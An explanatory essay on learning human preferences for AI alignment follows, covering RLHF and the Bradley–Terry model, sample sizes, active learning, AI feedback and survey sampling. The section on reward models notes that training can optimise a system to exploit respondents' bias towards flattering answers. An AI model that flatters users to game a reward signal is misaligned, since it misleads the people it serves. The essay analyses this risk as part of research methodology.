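# Using social science to learn human preferences for advanced AI: data, methods and limits

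## Why learning human preferences became a problem for social science

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. One approach is to learn human values from data. Researchers ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, train a machine-learning model to predict the replies, and then train the AI system to score highly according to that model. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued that the outcome depends as much on the people who answer as on the machine learning. They wanted psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to study the human side of the problem.

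A user might give an assistant a business plan that looks likely to lose money and ask it only to polish the wording. The assistant can warn the user at once, ask whether the user wants an assessment, or polish the text and say nothing about the plan's prospects. A developer has to train the assistant to do one of these, even though no calculation settles which is best and sensible people will disagree.

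### From human choices to a trained system

Developers usually train language models on human preferences in three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so developers first teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, a question called a pairwise comparison. They use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number for how good an answer is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

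People judge only a small part of what the system writes during this training. The reward model scores the rest, and Lambert describes its score as at best a proxy for the real objective, one that developers can over-optimise. Suppose respondents tend to favour answers that flatter the author of a business plan. The reward model picks up this tendency, and the last step of training then optimises the system's answers to exploit it, which makes the bias more serious than it would be in an opinion poll.

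RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after pretraining. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers increasingly use programs to check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. In the business-plan case, no program can verify that B is better than A, so the standard for judging them has to come from somewhere else.

Turning choices into scores needs a formula, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets

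P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 60% of answers favour A over B, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If 90% favour A, the difference is about 2.2. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, so comparisons can show that A is better than B without showing that either is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and adds that using the model does not imply that human values are a single number.

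The convenience comes at a price. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula and notes that practice often violates them:

- preferences are transitive, so that someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C;
- one number per answer captures everything that matters to the choice;
- only the difference between the two numbers affects the probability;
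- comparisons are independent of one another, with no effect of who is answering.

The last assumption matters a good deal here because a 60% choice rate can arise when every respondent wavers, or when six in ten firmly want A and four in ten firmly want B. The formula gives 0.41 in both cases, although a developer might reasonably treat a divided public differently from a hesitant one. The assumptions also determine what the model predicts for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two differences add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, whatever people would say if asked.

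How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes that the Bradley-Terry model was first used to match players in games, and argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several drafts, but the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter when training averages scores over many outputs.

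### Preferences, values and what people would say on reflection

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown by a choice or stated in an answer. A value is a consideration that the person treats as a reason for preferring some options to others. People can share a preference but hold different values. In the business-plan case, two respondents may both rank B above A, one because the user asked only about wording, the other because unrequested bad news hurts people. If they then learn that the user is calm, experienced and about to sign a large loan, they may well disagree about which option is better.

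Alignment research has been careless with this distinction. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that authors used values, goals and preferences interchangeably to describe what AI should align with. They propose treating values as the most general and abstract, goals as what values become in a given context, and preferences, which follow from both, as priorities among options. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 90% treated values as measurable.

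Those percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on preference-based training and related methods, so it was likely to lean towards preferences. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. But the other review started from a general database search and found the same loose usage, so the basic finding is fairly reliable.

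People can have preferences and values they haven't thought about. A considered judgement is the answer someone gives after getting relevant information, time and counterarguments. A respondent who picks A at a glance might switch to C after learning that the user's accountant delivered the same bad news last week.

Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases agree, after the person has revised each in light of the other. For example, someone may believe that an assistant should always share bad news, but also that an assistant asked to fix the commas in a wedding speech should not comment on the marriage. To reach equilibrium, they would have to revise the principle or the judgement. Irving and Askell use the term more loosely, for the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge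 at hand and unlimited time to think. This is a considered judgement made under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe it, and Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual people.

Developers also set out how a model should act in behaviour documents, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Prose can state reasons, which a table of choices cannot. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that values are hard to distinguish from other signals in unstructured text, as they are in utility functions and preference orderings. If a document instructs a model to be honest and to respect the user's request, honesty supports A and respect for the request supports C.

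### The argument for studying the people who answer

Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex to capture in simple rules. By values they mean people's full set of detailed preferences, as opposed to broad goals such as happiness. Rules about values depend on facts and concepts that a system must first recognise correctly. Irving and Askell cite commercial gender classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Similarly, to follow the rule "Warn the user if the plan will fail", a system must be able to tell a doomed plan from an unusual one. People also have sound intuitions that they cannot state as rules. Documents that describe how an AI should behave don't remove these difficulties, because they consist largely of general guidance that a person or a system still has to apply to each case.

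The next premise is that people can judge particular cases even when they cannot state the rule they are applying. Given enough verdicts of "better" and "worse", a model could acquire the same approximate grasp of the rule that people have. In 2019 the supporting evidence came from Atari games, simple robotics tasks and small simulated worlds, which are very different from business advice. McKinlay and colleagues provide some support for the premise in their review, where they report that people struggle to express values without concrete examples. But people's verdicts may still be poor, so the next part of the argument concerns the respondents.

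Respondents' answers go wrong for several reasons. Cognitive and ethical biases distort quick judgements. Respondents also lack knowledge. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than a person can do in the time available. The correct answer may also depend on the community. In a trust game, where one player hands money to another who decides how much to return, the right amount to return varies with local expectations. A researcher may learn that amount by asking what people *should* return, but not by asking what most people do return. All of these problems can affect judgements of the business plan. A respondent may misjudge the margins, dislike the author's style, or come from a workplace where unrequested criticism is an insult.

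Nobody can settle by reasoning alone how bad the damage is or which ways of asking reduce it. OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) gives two examples. People's judgements of how wrong an action is can shift when the question includes the word "morally", and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex. The same respondents would thus produce different training data under different questionnaires. Irving and Askell conclude that researchers must run experiments on people, and that they can start before the machines are ready by having people play the AI's part, for instance in debates before a human judge. The argument for using people in place of AI is now dated, because it rested on language models being too weak in 2019 to discuss value-laden questions, but the reasons for studying the respondents have not changed.

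The argument's weakest point is its assumption that there is a right answer against which faulty answers can be measured. Suppose a respondent settles on A after hearing the case for honesty first, but would settle on C after hearing the case for restraint first. If more reflection would not bring the two answers together, there is no error to measure. Irving and Askell grant that people will not fit any philosophically consistent notion of values and that disagreements will persist even at reflective equilibrium, but they take this as another reason to do the research. Smart and colleagues object that optimising for preferences commits a developer to the belief that values are individual, static and open to maximisation, whereas anthropologists find them embedded in the life of a community. Both objections challenge a particular definition of values, but it remains just as necessary to find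 out how people actually answer, and the second objection widens the range of methods needed to do so.

Where disagreement remains, Irving and Askell see inaction as a fallback, in which the system delays or hands the question back for human deliberation. This is plausible for a decision that might be catastrophic. It helps less with the business plan, because saying nothing looks like inaction but is itself a choice, option C, that may lose the user money. Option B is closer to what Irving and Askell have in mind, but it requires asking a question that some users will find intrusive.

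### Three subproblems, and a licence to intervene

Irving and Askell divide alignment by machine learning into three subproblems:

1. settle what is to count as a human value;
2. collect evidence from people by methods that are compatible with the answer to the first;
3. develop algorithms that learn dependably from this evidence and extend it to new cases.

They leave the third to machine-learning researchers. The compatibility requirement in the second is easy to overlook. If a developer defines values as considered judgements but then pays strangers for five-second choices between A and B, the data measure something else, and collecting more won't fix the mismatch.

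The paper's most useful point for a working social scientist is perhaps that alignment research can change the people it studies. Most social science tries to understand people as they are, so an intervention that changes the respondents spoils the result. Alignment needs the best version of what people want, which makes it closer to engineering. Researchers may train respondents, reword a question that confuses them, or drop people who give poor data. They may also give up on a type of question that people answer badly and train the system to express uncertainty there. Often they only need to learn that one way of asking is reliably better than another, not how good either is in absolute terms.

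This freedom has a limit. Irving and Askell mention in passing that researchers may remove respondents only if the filter does not create too much bias. Researchers can check the filter against known answers when the questions are factual, but the business plan question has no answer key. If a training course taught respondents to prize candour and a test then removed those who still chose C, the data would consistently favour A, but the researcher would have created that preference. Researchers therefore need scientific methods to check whether an intervention improved people's judgement or merely replaced it. Irving and Askell also worried that findings from such experiments might not carry over to far more capable systems, and could not rule out a need for tens of thousands of participants.

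### Who can do the work

Gates (2022) objected in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that readers took the earlier paper's title as an invitation to social scientists of every kind, when that paper described work for a few people with roughly doctoral training in quantitative cognitive science who can run experiments, write code and collaborate with machine-learning researchers. Gates, who had that training and had run experiments with thousands of participants, estimated that perhaps zero to two such positions opened each year. One applicant for a post at DeepMind reported that early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on human subjects.

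Gates also passed on what seemed the strongest criticism of the post, that it "conflates job security with true demand". One commenter, who claimed no expertise, thought the field could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over thirty years. Irving, by then at DeepMind, had commented under Gates's earlier post, *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*, that he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology.

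Gates seems right that the 2019 paper called for controlled experiments designed around particular algorithms. The vacancies of 2022 are a poor measure of how much remains to be learned. They also reflect a narrow view of the skills involved, because drawing a sample, wording a question and running a group discussion are separate skills that a cognitive scientist who can program may not have.

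## How many human judgements are needed

The number of answers the method needs determines whether a few specialists can do this work or it takes a small industry. Each comparison is a short task with two possible replies, but the total can reach millions for four reasons.

People's answers are noisy. Someone who picks A over B one day may pick B the next, and two people with the same outlook may read the question differently. An assistant is also used in many kinds of situation, and a developer can learn little about how it should handle a medical complaint from a thousand answers about business plans. Groups of people differ too, so a developer who wants to know what nurses prefer has to ask nurses. The situations multiply as the system learns to do more. Irving and Askell point out that a learned model of better and worse is accurate only where it has applicable data, so the questions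 have to change along with the system. For example, developers don't need to ask whether an assistant should phone a user's bank about a bad business plan until it can make phone calls.

Repeating the same question to more people cures only the noise.

### From one question to ten thousand

Suppose researchers want to know whether a population prefers B to A or is evenly split. They choose a test that reports a preference 5% of the time when none exists (a two-sided 5% test) and that detects a real split of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). If a share p of the population prefers B, the number of answers required is approximately

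n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 194 answers for a 60/40 split, 783 for 55/45 and about 19,600 for 51/49. A dozen answers will usually reveal a 90/10 split. The answers must be independent. A hundred replies from one person, or from a language model prompted to play a hundred people, provide far less information than a hundred independent answers.

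Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 kinds of situation and the developer wants a separate estimate for each of 10 groups. Those 10,000 questions require 1.94 million answers at 194 each, or 7.83 million if the typical split is 55/45. Even with this many answers, some results would be wrong. At the 5% level, about 500 of the 10,000 tests would falsely show a preference if every group were evenly split on everything, and about 2,000 would fail to detect one if every split were really 60/40. Showing that two groups differ takes more answers per group. Researchers need about 388 from each to establish that one group stands at 60% and another at 50%.

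Irving and Askell reached a similar order of magnitude without this kind of calculation. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they wrote that the work might take several thousand people, or even tens of thousands, to complete millions or perhaps tens of millions of short interactions, which is about a thousand per person. They were considering how to train artificial general intelligence, and their count included judging debates as well as giving simple answers. They reasoned that more samples mean less noise and more safety, so a developer who does not know how many are needed should want a lot. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives no point at which to stop, and collecting another million quick answers uses money that could pay for better ones. At one minute an answer, 1.94 million answers take about 32,000 hours, or sixteen people working full time for a year, which a large AI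 company can afford. If each answer took twenty minutes, to allow for reading and discussion, the same work would take about 320 people a year.

### Borrowing answers from similar cases

A reward model scores every situation with the same parameters, so a human judgement about one case also changes its predictions for others. In practice, therefore, nobody estimates 10,000 numbers separately. A simple model shows how sharing parameters can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed.

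Suppose the score difference between B and A is the sum of a term for the situation and a term for the group. The model then has 1,009 quantities to estimate (1,000 for the situations and nine for the differences between the ten groups) instead of 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of answers needed for a given average precision is proportional to the number of quantities estimated, so about 196,000 answers (194 × 1,009) are enough instead of 1.94 million. Suppose instead that 50 features, such as how much money is at stake and whether the user asked for an opinion, describe every situation adequately. If each group gives its own weight to each feature, there are 500 quantities to estimate and the total drops to 97,000.

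The first model assumes that a group which favours frankness more than average does so by the same amount in every situation. If salespeople want blunt warnings about business plans but none about wedding speeches, the model will estimate something in between and be wrong about both. Collecting more answers will only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong figure. The second model assumes that its 50 features cover everything that matters, so it fails if they leave out, say, whether the user has already signed the loan.

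Survey statisticians often use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with few answers. This improves accuracy on average, but it misrepresents small groups with unusual views. Suppose 80% of a group prefer A, against 40% of the whole population, and the model gives the overall average the weight of 80 answers. With only 20 answers from the group, the estimate is (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / 100 = 48%, which turns a large majority for A into a narrow minority. Researchers can look for such failures by leaving whole groups or kinds of situation out of the training data and checking the predictions for them, but this too requires answers from the people concerned.

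### What developers have collected

The first experiments were small. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about 700 human comparisons to teach simulated robots to move and about 5,500 to train an agent on an Atari game. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the data held between about 0.2 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, however, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported about 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2. They gathered them in weekly batches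 because each new version of the model wrote answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, so the reward model needed new comparisons.

Since then, language models have come to label most of the data in the largest published collections. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and used 26 million of them. People checked a much smaller set, and language models guided by those checks labelled the rest. Among datasets that people labelled directly, Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has about 40,000 comparisons, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected almost 200,000 from people in five countries for the Community Alignment dataset. Companies with the leading commercial models rarely publish such counts, and their collections may well be larger.

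Llama 2's total is therefore already within Irving and Askell's range for interactions. But InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, which would be only four for each of ten groups. With so few people, their answers could not have shown what the public wants, however many prompts were used.

### Close calls and missing links

Counting comparisons can also mislead because some comparisons are far more informative than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties of the data that determine how fast a reward model learns.

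The number of judgements needed depends partly on the margin, the difference between the true scores of two options. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when the margin is wide. The sample-size formula gives 194 answers for a 60/40 split (a margin of 0.41) and 783 for a 55/45 split (a margin of 0.20), so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

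The other property is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons people made let researchers estimate the comparisons that will matter later. If respondents compare A with B and C with D but never compare an option from one pair with an option from the other, researchers cannot use the data to rank A against C. Weak links between options cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose researchers collect 600 answers about four nearly equal options. If they use a chain (A–B, B–C, C–D), each link gets 200 answers. If they cover all six possible pairs, each pair gets only 100, but the other pairs also provide indirect evidence about it. Both designs estimate A against B equally precisely. For A against D, the chain's estimate has three times the variance because it adds up the errors of three links.

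The formal definition extends this to models that score answers by their features. Pukdee and colleagues take any two scoring functions the model could learn and divide the functions' disagreement on the training pairs by their disagreement on the test cases. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. When it is near zero, two reward models can agree on nearly every question that people answered and still behave differently in use.

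To try this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following questions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin learned | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
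| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points even though the number of comparisons was the same each time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, which leaves them poorly connected to general questions. Four datasets are too few to establish a general link between connectivity and accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model, not with people. Still, anyone planning a survey can fairly safely assume that ten thousand answers about the wrong situations will be much less useful than the same number about relevant ones.

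When Pukdee and colleagues shrank all the score differences in their simulations, choosing better-connected comparisons did not improve accuracy. They also simulated choices that did not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted choice rates from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points for these choices, compared with a drop from 6.9 to 2.8 points for choices that followed the formula. Some of the remaining 6.6-point error came from the formula itself, and no amount of data would remove it. More data would also not correct mistakes that most respondents share.

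Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, calculate how much clear preferences help a model learn. They study regret, the average reward lost because the option a trained model ranks highest is not truly the best. Their upper limit on regret is proportional to the model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The value of α reflects how clear people's preferences are assumed to be, from 0, which assumes nothing, towards 1, where close calls disappear. To halve the limit, a developer must cut the squared error to an eighth of its value at α = 0, a quarter at α = 0.5 and about a half as α approaches 1. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual learning may be faster.

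Developers should collect judgements on close calls as well as clear preferences. In this theory, getting a close call wrong does little harm because the two options have nearly the same score. That is true when the public is hesitant, but when it is evenly divided, either choice fails half the users badly. Dropping the contested questions would make the dataset look more efficient but remove much of what it was collected to find out.

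### Choosing which question to ask next

Researchers can also reduce the number of answers they need by using earlier answers to choose the next question, a method called active learning. In many existing versions, they choose the question with the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes effort when the aim is to get the direction of each preference right. Suppose the estimated margin is 2.0 ± 1.5 on one question and 0.1 ± 0.4 on another. The first interval is wider but lies entirely above zero, so the direction is settled and only the second question needs more answers. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, researchers subtract the size of the estimated margin from the half-width of the interval and ask the question with the largest result. Here the results are −0.5 for the first question and 0.3 for the second.

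The gain can be large in theory. Suppose there are d unrelated questions, all clear except one, whose margin is a small number ε. A rule that asks them nearly evenly needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it asks the clear questions about as often as the close one. Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 questions and a margin of 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

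This fiftyfold saving depends on only one question being a close call. Each question needs effort proportional to one over its squared margin, so if 50 of the 100 questions had margins of 0.1, the total would be 50 + 5,000 = 5,050, and active selection would save only about half. Questions about values probably look more like this second case. The proofs also assume that no question is an exact tie. On a perfectly divided question, the interval never excludes zero, and the rule would keep collecting answers until the budget ran out. A survey using this rule would need an extra instruction to stop once a split is evidently close to even and record the division as a finding.

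Using earlier answers to choose later questions has further drawbacks. Zhao and Jun's second algorithm is guaranteed to get every direction right with high probability, but it ends by repeating all the questions from its main phase, because its confidence bounds do not hold for answers that influenced which questions came next. The selected answers also overrepresent hard cases, so they need correction before anyone can use them to estimate the public's overall views. Zhao and Jun report that, in tests on Anthropic's public preference data, the simpler rule was more accurate on new pairs than five alternatives, including random choice. However, that dataset has one fixed label per pair, so the tests could not show what happens when a researcher asks many people a close question.

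Researchers can also choose which answers people compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common method in which a model writes N answers, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the rest. In one experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary comparisons with N = 2, although the model had to write twice as many answers. The best of sixteen answers tends to be much better than the one it is paired with, which makes the pair easy to learn from. But a large N also narrows the range of answers compared, and in a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

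Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, because they say a tournament finds the best of N answers in at most log₂ N comparisons. But log₂ N is the number of rounds. Sixteen answers need four rounds but fifteen comparisons, since every answer except the winner has to lose once. If people judged the answers in pairs, choosing 2,048 winners from sixteen answers each would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 they are supposed to replace. A reward model picked the winners in the experiment, so it did not test how much human effort this would take. The advice may still be good for sixteen pictures, where a person can spot the best at a glance, but it is almost certainly not good for sixteen assessments of a business plan.

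### Whether AI feedback makes the sum obsolete

One objection to the whole calculation is that it treats the machine as starting from nothing, while a modern language model has been trained on an enormous amount of moral argument, advice and complaint. Irving and Askell expected text to replace some human samples, but wrote that a developer would ideally treat it only as information about the world and use human answers to separate the good patterns from the bad. Language models have since turned out to learn a good deal about good and bad from the text as well. In the comparison of four datasets above, the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a final layer that turned its internal representation of an answer into a score. Ten thousand comparisons were enough to reach 74–82% accuracy because most of what the reward model needed was already in that representation.

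Developers have gone further and let the model do the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave a language model a written principle and two answers to a prompt, asked it which answer fitted the principle better, and used its choice as training data. They produced about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness this way, while about 135,000 on helpfulness still came from people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human feedback for training systems to summarise text. Human raters preferred summaries from the system trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline trained on neither kind of feedback 71% of the time. The system trained on human feedback was preferred to the baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

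This is strong evidence against paying people for millions of routine judgements. Where nearly everyone agrees and the agreement is well documented in writing, a machine can supply the label, and the figure of 1.94 million is far too high. The evidence is much weaker for contested questions, because people judge summaries by fairly similar standards. A principle of honesty and respect does not settle whether the model should warn the business plan's author, and a model that applies the principle 10 million times only repeats one interpretation. The sample-size formula does not apply here, because it assumes that errors are independent and average out, while labels from a single model share its errors.

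Researchers therefore still need people's answers to find out where the public is divided, and along which lines, and to decide which principles to write down and which should prevail when they conflict. They also need people's answers to check the machine's labels, which is a smaller job than producing them. To estimate within three percentage points how often a model's labels agree with a group's answers, researchers need about 1,070 randomly chosen cases, or 10,700 for ten groups. Even a model that perfectly predicts the majority answer will match only 60% of individual answers on a question that splits people 60/40. Researchers will also learn little about rare failures from an average. If the model goes wrong in ten of the 1,000 kinds of situation, only about eleven of the 1,070 cases will come from those ten, and none will come from a kind of situation that arose after the sample was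 drawn.

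## Whom to ask, and whether a language model can answer for them

All of these sample sizes assume that respondents are drawn at random from the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Very few preference datasets come close to random sampling. Developers have mostly asked whoever was easy to recruit, and some researchers now propose skipping recruitment and having a language model answer as a person with a given description would.

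A random draw also needs a population to draw from. For the business plan, this could be the assistant's users, all adults in the countries where the company sells it, or the employees and lenders who would lose money if the plan failed. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an account of a workshop on public feedback about AI, notes that the choice affects which concerns count as important. The choice can't be settled by a sampling method, but it determines what counts as an error. A survey of users, for example, leaves out a large part of the country, which is an error if the developer wants to know about the whole country but not if it only wants to know about users.

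### Where respondents come from

Developers often rely on paid annotators, who learn guidelines and then label large numbers of answers. Annotators can take on specialised work, but there are few of them; InstructGPT used about 40. An annotator who applies the guidelines faithfully is reporting the developer's preference, which is useful for training but doesn't show what anyone else wants.

Online panels such as Prolific and YouGov are lists of people who have signed up to answer questions for money. Researchers can quickly recruit thousands of members and set quotas for traits such as age and gender. But the members chose to join, and nobody knows exactly how they differ from people who did not. Dai reports that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who takes part. Open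 sign-up also makes fraud easier. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, pointed out in 2026 that someone running five AI accounts, each answering 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to remove fake respondents and found that matching people to voter files increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

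A company can most easily reach the users of its own product, who judge the assistant on problems they really have. Anthropic (2026) reports interviewing 81,000 users of its Claude models. Such a study leaves out everyone who gave up on the assistant or never wanted one.

In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random, so every member of the population has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. Pew's American Trends Panel is recruited this way. Its members answer fewer than two surveys a month on average and receive about $11 for each, so a cheat would earn only about $22 a month. Some of the people selected refuse, so the sample is still partly self-selected. The method is slower than an online panel, but a large company could use it. At 20 comparisons a survey, the 1.94 million answers calculated earlier would take 97,000 completed surveys and just over $1 million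 in payments, plus the cost of recruiting and running the panel.

### Errors that more answers do not remove

Coverage error arises when a survey cannot reach part of the population. Self-selection adds further error when people who choose to answer hold different views from those who don't. Suppose the public is evenly split between A, warning the user at once, and C, saying nothing, but people who prefer A care more about the subject. If 2% of them respond and only 1% of the others do, two thirds of the answers will favour A. The estimate will be 67%, with a margin of error of 3 points for 1,000 answers and 0.3 points for 100,000, but the true figure is 50%. A random sample of 400 people would be far more useful, even with a margin of 5 points.

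Researchers try to correct such errors by weighting. If people under 40 make up half the population but a quarter of the sample, each of their answers counts double, and each answer from an older person counts two thirds. This works when the young people who responded resemble those who did not. In the example above, the sample could match the census perfectly on age, gender and education and still give 67%, because in every group the people who prefer A are twice as likely to respond.

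Weighting also reduces precision. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If a group is half the population but supplies only 100 of 1,000 answers, its answers get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56. The 1,000 answers then give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

Anthropic's survey of the American public is an example of a careful online panel. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over, with quotas within each state. The researchers weighted the answers to census figures for state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and reported a sampling error of ±0.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have an error of ±0.43, so the uneven weights make the survey about as precise as a simple random sample half its size. That loss is reasonable in exchange for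 having enough people in most of the small states. But the ±0.6 covers only chance error. The survey reached only people who use the internet, and the weighting treats their answers as representative of people of the same age and education who don't.

The weights also don't adjust for how much people use AI, which matters for some questions. Of those who use AI at work every day, 54% worry that it will take jobs, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. If panel members use AI more than other people of their age and education, the headline figure of 64% is probably too low. On other questions, the difference would hardly matter. About 6% of Americans use AI daily both at work and at home. They are less worried than the public about every harm on the list, but 74% of them want the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone. A company that surveyed only its heaviest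 users would underestimate the public's fears but get its views on regulation roughly right, and it would need to survey non-users too to know which results were misleading.

People missed by online surveys are hard to reach in other ways. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reviews the work of ten teams that the company funded to let the public help decide rules for AI. Most of the teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. Some found that the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. The team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, also struggled to transcribe participants' discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech-recognition software handled these languages badly.

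### Twenty answers from one person

Researchers can save on recruitment by putting many questions to each person. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 20 situations, and the researchers pool all 20,000 answers to estimate how often the public prefers candour to restraint. Someone who wants candour in one situation tends to want it in the next, so the answers are not independent. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one answer is no guide to the same person's other answers, and 1 if each person always answers alike. With m answers a person, the variance of the pooled estimate grows by the factor

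1 + (m − 1)ρ,

called the design effect. For 20 answers and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 20,000 answers carry the information of about 6,900 independent ones. Further answers from the same people add less and less. At this correlation, 1,000 people can never supply more than the equivalent of 10,000 independent answers (1,000 / 0.1), and 40 annotators can never supply more than 400, however long they work.

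The correction does not apply to a question that each person answers once. If the researchers want to know what share of the public prefers A for the business plan, they have 1,000 answers from 1,000 people, and judging 19 other situations does not make that estimate less precise. In principle, the earlier design with 1,000 situations and 10 groups needs only 194 people per group, or 1,940 in all, if each person can judge all 1,000 situations. But the errors would be correlated across situations. If the 194 nurses happen to be franker than nurses in general, the estimates for nurses will lean towards candour in every situation, and a reward model trained on the pooled answers will learn the same bias.

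### How the results change with the respondents

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much the choice of respondents matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. They recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US, matching both samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from AI, partly in their own words. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something people around them disagree on. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the participant's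 profile.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Counting only US participants moved PaLM 2 down four places. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

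Kirk and colleagues also drew small groups from the US and UK samples, let each group choose its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the public badly. In the US, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from everybody. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for non-white people. No model pleased a majority. When Americans saw replies from the most popular model and three others, they preferred the most popular one only 45% of the time.

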